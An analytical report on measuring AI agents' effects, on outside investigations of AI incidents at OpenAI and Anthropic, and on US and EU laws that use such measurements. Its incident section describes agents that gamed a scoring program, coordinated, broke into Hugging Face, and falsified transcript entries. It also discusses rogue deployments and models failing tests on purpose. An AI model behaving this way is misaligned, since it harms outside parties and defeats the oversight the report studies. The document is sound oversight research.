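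Developers who saved that much time on all their work would complete about 2.3 times as many tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which completed tasks rose by only 26 per cent. It also cites a study of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Their weekly number rose by 12.9 to 21.8 per cent at Microsoft but by only 7.5 to 8.7 per cent at Accenture.

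The laboratory and field results may both be right. If Copilot cut the time spent on 37 per cent of a developer's work by 55.8 per cent and did not speed up the rest, total output would rise by 26 per cent. The other 63 per cent could be meetings, reviews and work on unfamiliar old code. A company considering a new agent should find out what share of its employees' time goes on the tested task before it uses a laboratory result to estimate savings on wages.

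The gap between performance in tests and in ordinary use can be even wider in medicine. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues cite a study of triage systems that did well in laboratory tests but made "little to no difference" in clinics.

### What economic data leave out

Official labour statistics record jobs, hours and pay, but generally not whether a person or an agent did a given task. If agents began doing a third of the bookkeeping at a firm with ten bookkeepers, the firm's employment figures would not change until it hired or dismissed someone. Even then, the cause might be unclear. At Brookings' April 2026 event *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy*, Ray Perrault of Stanford's AI Index said that some companies blame AI for layoffs that may be a correction for overhiring during the pandemic.

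Adoption surveys show how many organisations use AI, but not how extensively they use it. According to figures presented at the event, 88 per cent of organisations use AI in at least one business function, but this figure counts a company with one chatbot the same as a company with a thousand agents. Sharat Raghavan of LinkedIn said there are plenty of data on adoption, skills and which jobs AI could affect, but that these don't show whether AI makes anyone more productive.

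Private companies hold much of the remaining data, but each has only a part. OpenAI and Anthropic can see what people ask their agents to do, and LinkedIn can see which skills employers advertise for. Usually only the employer knows whether the agent's work was useful. Anthropic estimated from what freelancers would charge for similar work that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026, but it can't observe whether anyone used the result.

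Measures of volume can't replace measures of completed work or its quality. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but as Virtualization Review (2026) points out, tokens are not completed work. Similarly, *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that the amount programmers typed grew by 587 characters a month among AI users and by 75 among others, but more typing doesn't necessarily mean better software.

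A statistics agency could learn more by asking employers about specific work, such as the share of last month's invoices that an agent paid without anyone opening them. The answers would be comparable across companies that use different models, a comparison that can't be made from any single AI company's logs.

### Who is in the data, and who controls it

The people and agents in these studies are not typical. Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through events for agent builders and their own professional networks. Their main results exclude agents that companies had abandoned before the survey, so the agents they describe are probably more successful than the average attempt to build one.

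Unrecorded failures could also inflate the average success rating in SWE-chat. A model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would fall to 51 if abandoned, unrecorded sessions made up 30 per cent of the total and each scored zero. A single project can also dominate such data. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* limited each project to four sessions because a random sample of 100 would have included about 31 from one project.

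Anthropic's sample of tool calls has a different bias, because it overrepresents jobs that take many calls. Software engineering accounts for almost half of the calls, but coding agents tend to make many calls per job, so coding's share of jobs may be well below half. For example, if a coding job took 100 calls and a refund took four, equal numbers of each would make coding 96 per cent of the calls.

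AI companies also decide which questions to study and which results to publish. All six researchers behind the Codex study worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. Their figures may well be accurate, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis, and the company might never publish an unflattering result.

Companies' safety disclosures are patchy. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Some of those companies may have safeguards they don't publicise, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments when asked to correct their entries. Disclosure about the underlying models has declined. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with low marks for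 information about what happens after release.

Researchers have found some ways around this. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had left in public projects, for a total of 20,574 sessions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that runs it, which requires no usage data. But code shows only what an agent can do without asking, not how often users let it. And public programming projects provide little evidence about agents that handle bank payments or medical records.

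Outsiders will probably need the companies' cooperation for those. A company could run a classifier written by independent researchers on its own logs and give the researchers only the totals. The researchers would choose the question without reading any customer's messages, though they would still have to trust the company to include all the logs.

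## Incident investigations and assessments inside AI companies

AI companies hold records that can be used to learn things usage statistics don't show, such as why a group of agents broke into another company's computers, or how much a company's models are speeding up its own research. Outsiders see these records only when a company gives them access. They have used this access both to investigate a particular incident and to assess how a company builds and uses its models.

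### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can attack software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended.

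The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI added the last question and chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

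The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied transcripts from a much larger set of agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the agents that wrote them appeared in its transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Other investigators could use the same check because it compares one set of records with another, although in this case OpenAI supplied both.

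About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The test's design explains much of their behaviour. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they could produce the answers the scoring program expected. But they assumed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's set-up didn't include the check they were trying to get around, so they could have passed by submitting the answers.

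If METR's account is right, removing impossible tasks would do more to prevent cheating than guarding the solutions better, because those tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. The Decoder had earlier reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions, which would have made better protection the obvious response.

METR also found extensive coordination. One agent sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR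 thinks the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this, which supports Tabassi and colleagues' view that some behaviour emerges only from a network.

### What the investigators could not settle

METR inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, which can be incomplete. It could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another, but METR's investigation did not cover training. METR also doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

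Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out more sophisticated ones, since a successful forgery might leave no trace. The sample also included only agents that had used the board, so METR could not compare them with the far larger number that never did, which might have shown how the two groups differed.

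The volume of text was another problem. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours to read, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

METR therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though that model had taken part in the attack. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made the attackers look better than they were. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any. Investigators in a later inquiry could have models from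 two developers analyse the same random sample of transcripts, then check where the results differ. The company would have to be willing to show its transcripts to a rival's model.

### Anthropic's account of its own incidents

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer that their systems had hacked outsiders during tests (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Anthropic examined four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

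The two sets of incidents therefore seem to have had different causes. Anthropic's models had false information about where they were, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and carried on. A company could prevent many cases like Anthropic's by checking its network settings before each test, but this would protect less well against agents that try to get out of the test environment.

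These findings don't show that Anthropic's models are more honest than OpenAI's, because Anthropic investigated itself and findings about concealment depend heavily on the definition. METR found clear interest in altering transcripts among at least 20 per cent of the OpenAI agents, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent. To compare the companies, one outside group would have to apply the same criteria to both sets of transcripts.

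### Plans for the next incident

METR published a plan for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (2026) sets out which questions an outside investigation should answer, what access it might need and how to share the findings. The Decoder reports that, under the plan, companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally carry out these investigations, or at least review them.

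Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI agreement closely resemble questions in the plan, and these six are mostly useful for reconstructing the last incident. The agreement left out the three questions in the plan that would help most in predicting the next one: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

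In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published US government guidance on incidents, which lists ten voluntary practices. They recommend that companies prepare by setting severity criteria, running drills, opening a channel for reports from outsiders and finding independent auditors to work with. After an incident, companies should collect, retain and analyse evidence, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

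The Hugging Face case shows why companies need to plan how they retain evidence. Routine resets had erased parts of many transcripts. OpenAI also could not supply timestamps for each action with the time and computing power available, so METR had to reconstruct the timestamps. A company could avoid both problems by copying each action, with its timestamp, to storage that the agents cannot reach.

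The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, a refund agent might come across the password for the shop's payroll system and not use it. Near-misses probably outnumber incidents, so recording them would give researchers more cases to learn from before anyone suffers a loss. But the agencies leave a common severity score for future work. Until one exists, a company that reports 20 incidents may simply be recording them more carefully than one that reports two.

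### One assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployments" inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than investigating an incident that had already happened. Rogue deployments are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each company also shared confidential information about the model's abilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential details could be published, and then wrote the public report. Because METR assessed companies rather than products, it could cover models that nobody outside the companies had seen, and it can repeat the assessment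 without waiting for a release.

METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face attack four months later partly fits that forecast, because hundreds of agents worked together for days in ways OpenAI had not permitted. But OpenAI had started those runs itself, so they were not clearly a rogue deployment in METR's sense.

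The four companies could not block the public report, but they could redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves. They could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of that information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left. The companies that stay in such a scheme may therefore look safer than the industry as a whole.

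METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A careful author might leave out such claims anyway, so readers can't tell which omissions were made to preserve good relations.

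### How fast research is moving at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment examined a single company, Anthropic, in much more depth to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

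METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
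| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last row could mean that scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up comes from an error in the baseline. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lewis's objection to Epoch AI's index applies here too, because the "1.9 times" figure depends on the assumption that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024. The 95 per cent interval does not cover uncertainty about that assumption.

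Faster improvement could have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress has doubled, each calendar year would bring an extra year of progress at the old rate, with about 0.8 years of that coming from AI and 0.2 from other changes. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

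Outsiders could not have made the same estimate from public data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone fit a single jump in ability without a lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends on scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators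 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it implied that the speed-up was safely below two when the estimate was close to two and uncertain.

Such wording matters when a company has tied precautions to a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

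### Why access is not the same as evidence

The public can check little of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is convenient for Anthropic, but it is also serious, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help competitors do the same and so increase the risk that METR was assessing.

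Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading AI companies have promised to let evaluators in. Access only allows assessors to look. To produce evidence, they also need a claim precise enough to test and a method that could show it to be false. Other people need enough detail to judge whether the conclusion follows.

Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An accountant can audit a company's books because there are standard ways to state a profit and check it. Cotra says that AI companies don't make standardised claims about safety, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Assessors therefore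 have to rely on expert judgement, and Cotra argues that nobody can build safety standards on judgements that others cannot examine.

The Anthropic assessment has some of this weakness. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A second group with the same access might have reached a different figure. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what was measured in any safety evaluation and which claims those measurements support. The measurements in the Anthropic assessment were mostly scores on tasks with clear answers. They are reasonable evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on such tasks, but weak evidence about research that needs judgement, where METR's and Epoch AI's other tests found that agents performed well below experts.

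METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under its transparency approach, published on 14 October 2026, it could also disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that most of the supporting evidence is missing, but they still can't evaluate it. A second assessor could read the same material and publish a separate estimate without revealing any of it. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the company.

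The access an assessor needs depends on the claim being assessed. To study Anthropic's pace, METR needed data about training, such as computing power and internal scores. To explain an incident, investigators need complete transcripts and a chance to question the model, which METR did not have at OpenAI. Assessment is harder still when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need to examine such a model's inner workings as well as its behaviour.

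### Who pays, who does the work and who can publish

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

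METR meets the financial part of this standard fairly well. It is funded by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It took no payment for its work at OpenAI or Anthropic. Operational independence is harder to achieve. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits in six days at OpenAI, and could not have done the analysis without them. Torchbearer Community, a group critical of current evaluation practice, points out that evaluators also depend on companies for access, timing and the terms of confidentiality agreements.

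This dependence has not kept METR from publishing unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the company had relied on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it poor evidence about risk. Dependence is more likely to affect decisions that readers never see, such as which redactions to contest. METR says it was aware during the Hugging Face investigation that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls.

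Publication terms have varied widely, even between projects at the same company. For their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had agreed to terms that predated the new arrangement.

| Work | What METR could examine | What the company could do to the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Best internal models and confidential information from four companies | Redact its own information, or leave silently |
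| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, but not the main model | Redact anything confidential |
| Misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Redact or veto; Anthropic did neither |
| Research speed at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data, without unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | Redact anything confidential; Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

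The review that Anthropic could have vetoed appeared in full, while the assessment with far more access lost most of its key evidence. The greater access contributed to that loss, because an assessor who sees more secrets has more that a company will want to remove. A right to publish therefore needs to cover the supporting evidence as well as the conclusion. The terms could require a neutral third party to rule on disputed redactions within a fixed number of days. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

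These assessments need relatively few staff. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks is about 28 person-weeks, so doing the same at four companies twice a year would take about 220 person-weeks, or five people working full-time. It is harder to find people with the right expertise at more than one organisation, so that the field doesn't rely on METR's judgement alone. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

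Assessors that hold several companies' secrets also attract attackers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending. A new assessor would need to spend similar amounts on security before any company could reasonably trust it with unreleased models, so a budget for outside assessment should cover security as well as researchers' salaries.

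## How measurements enter laws, standards and company rules

When METR judged that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, the consequences depended mostly on Anthropic's own policy, because no US law sets a threshold of that kind. A measurement has consequences only if a rule connects five things: the decision to be made, the claim it rests on, the evidence for that claim, the harm a mistake in each direction would cause, and the person or body that acts on the result.

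A bank, for example, may have to decide whether an agent can issue refunds under $100 without a clerk. The claim that the agent gets fewer than one refund in 1,000 wrong is supported by about 3,000 runs without an error on a random sample of the bank's own cases. The bank loses money on bad refunds if it removes the clerk too early, and pays for unnecessary checks if it waits too long. The head of payments acts on the result and can bring the clerk back if errors rise.

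### A 40-hour threshold

Suppose a law requires an outside security review before a developer releases an agent with a 50 per cent time horizon above 40 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The best estimate is well below the threshold, but the interval extends above it, so whether the agent needs a review depends on how the law treats uncertainty.

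| When the law requires a review | Result for this agent | Best estimate at which the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is above 40 hours | No review | 40 hours |
| The regulator shows that the horizon is above 40 hours | No review, because the interval starts at 5.3 | about 91 hours |
| The developer fails to show that the horizon is below 40 hours | Review, because the interval ends at 66 | about 7 hours |
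| The best estimate is above 10 hours (a fourfold safety margin) | Review | 10 hours |

The last column assumes that the interval keeps the same proportions for other agents. Its upper end is 5.5 times the best estimate, so a developer could show that an agent's horizon is below 40 hours only if the best estimate were below 40/5.5, or 7.3 hours. Its lower end is the best estimate divided by 2.26, so a regulator could show that the horizon is above 40 hours only if the best estimate were above 40 × 2.26, or about 91 hours. Between 7.3 and 91 hours, neither could prove their claim, so the outcome would depend on who has the burden of proof. At the November doubling time of 3.6 months, agents' horizons would take about 13 months to cross that range.

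The burden of proof also affects who wants better tests. A developer that has to prove its agent is below the threshold has a reason to pay for more long tasks, because a narrower interval might spare it the review. If the regulator has to prove the agent is above the threshold, a vague result suits the developer. But a developer can't prove its agent is below the threshold when nobody knows how to measure it, as when METR could give no reliable upper limit for Claude Mythos Preview. Every model that can't be measured would then need a review, even if it is harmless.

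A legislator could also start from the costs. Suppose the true horizon is equally likely to be above or below 12 hours, and the upper half follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance that it exceeds 40 hours is then about 8.3 per cent. If F is the cost of an unnecessary review and M is the cost of missing an agent that needed one, a review is worthwhile when 0.083M exceeds 0.917F, or when M is more than about 11 times F. If an unnecessary review costs $2 million in fees and delay, the agent should have one whenever a miss would cost more than about $22 million.

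A safety margin has to allow for progress between tests as well as for measurement error. If a developer tests its best agent every six months and horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons grow about 3.2-fold between tests. To keep an agent from passing 40 hours unnoticed, the law would have to require a review at about 12.6 hours, just above the 12-hour agent's horizon. With yearly tests, horizons would grow tenfold between tests, so the trigger would have to be four hours and more agents would need review.

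None of this tests the rule's assumption that agents with time horizons above 40 hours can do harm that a security review would prevent. Time horizons can't establish this, so the legislator would need evidence from uplift studies and past incidents, and some reason to think that reviewers find the problems they look for.

### Company frameworks and safety cases

Most existing thresholds are in companies' own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a developer tests for, the results that would concern it and the precautions it would then take. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The developer chooses the tests, usually runs them, and decides what to do about the results. It can replace an outdated test or relax an inconvenient threshold within days.

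Some frameworks also use safety cases, an idea from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework provides for a safety case review before release once a model reaches certain levels of ability.

The bank's main claim might be that the refund agent can't lose more than $10,000 in a day. Two limits in the payment software would support this claim: it rejects any refund above $100, and it stops after 100 refunds a day. The bank can check both limits by testing ordinary software, and the argument holds even if the agent is careless or an attacker has taken it over. A different safety case might use the agent's failure on a set of tests as evidence that it is unable to commit fraud. That argument would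 no longer hold if the agent had recognised the tests and failed on purpose.

Writing down a safety case shows which measurement its argument depends on most, and lets an outsider challenge that part, as METR did with an Anthropic risk report in May. But someone with the power to reject the safety case still needs to read it. If only the developer reads it, it may just be a better-organised account of a decision the developer has already made.

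### Three state laws

US states have begun to turn these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish such frameworks, including the laws in California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, reports that it covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework and follow it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no specific standards for what developers disclose. They must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, which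 the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold and takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes what the act requires of developers. They must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers must summarize their risk assessments in that report and state how much outsiders took part in them. They must also review their frameworks every year and send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of risks from their internal use of the models.

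Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. New York's penalties start at $1 million and reach $3 million for repeat violations, while California caps them at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

Neither law sets a test result at which a developer must hold back a model. A developer that has put a 40-hour threshold in its framework can break the law by ignoring it, but it would be very hard to show that a developer had broken the law if it had promised only to "consider autonomy carefully". The laws therefore give companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague, although New York requires them to describe how they define and assess their thresholds.

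Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, which must take place every year. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). New York had passed a similar requirement and then removed it, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

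The Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but a developer could still pass by running a useless test it had promised. All three laws may face a federal challenge, because a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would have outsiders judge the frameworks themselves. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their framework, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The organisation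 would judge whether the framework, monitoring and precautions were adequate, and report at least every six months.

The bill would then give the developer 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier another seven to say whether the fixes are adequate. If new abilities made an earlier favourable report invalid, the verifier would have seven days to report this. The verifier would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

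Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to assess whether precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is the weak point, because verifiers could disagree about the probability of a catastrophe and no current test could show which of them was right. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple reading, the precautions are adequate if they keep the probability of that catastrophe below 5 per cent. A verifier that estimates 1 per cent would approve them, and one that estimates 10 per cent would reject them.

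The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed. The framework's evaluations and audits rely on methods that don't yet exist. Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant published methods, but could still act if there were none.

King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That makes the licensing office very important. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI, the government's existing AI testing centre (now CAISSI). An earlier draft gave many of the new office's responsibilities to CAISI's director. If the new office lacks people who can tell a good test from a bad one,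 verifiers will in effect set the standard, and developers will choose which verifier to use.

The bill is not law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the latest action was its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that no AI bill that cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

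### The EU's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from particular uses of AI. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

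The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and update it at least every six months for their most capable models. They also generally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Under the code, testers should give a model the tools and scaffolding that a realistic attacker could use, so the tests cover at least part of what the model could do as an agent.

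The EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply to systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Providers must show that these systems are suitably accurate and secure, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems after sale. The duties would cover an agent that assesses loan applications, but probably not an ordinary refund agent. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

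The postponement gives evaluators another year to work out how to show that a loan agent is accurate enough. Until then, evidence about dependability, logging and human review will have little legal force in the EU, except where other laws require it.

### Guidance written for agents

Two government programmes deal specifically with agents, and both are voluntary. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in early 2026, covers how agents prove their identity, what they have permission to do and how they communicate with other systems, according to Koch and Wellbrock. It doesn't require any testing. Its influence will depend on whether companies adopt the resulting standards and whether regulators or large customers begin to require them.

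Some of NIST's other work could feed into such standards. On 9 November it released a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which defines and classifies attacks on agentic systems and is open for comment until 18 December. Shared definitions are a modest step, but laboratories need them to compare results. For example, one laboratory might count a single unwanted tool call as "hijacking" an agent, while another counts only attacks that steal money.

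Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. When Raji and Bashir wrote their review, it appeared to be the only formal framework specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access, make named people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and help users understand their own responsibilities. Much of this advice suits companies that deploy agents, a group the US frontier laws leave out. But the framework is not legally binding, and it sets no error rate at which a company should stop using its agent.

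### Where rules for models fit agents badly

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act apply based on how much computing was used to train a model. That amount is easy to measure, but it doesn't reflect the model's scaffold or tools. GPT-5.4 passed almost three times as many tasks on Agents' Last Exam in one scaffold as in another, although its training was the same. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law excludes companies that only build on other developers' models. A company that connected a frontier model to a bank's payment system would therefore have no duties under the law, however much the connection changed what the model could do.

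Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that added a significant new feature to its own model might have to assess the model again and publish the results, but a customer that added the same feature would not. The bill and New York's law both exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute" to that harm. An agent is a model combined with other software, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies after almost any accident involving an agent.

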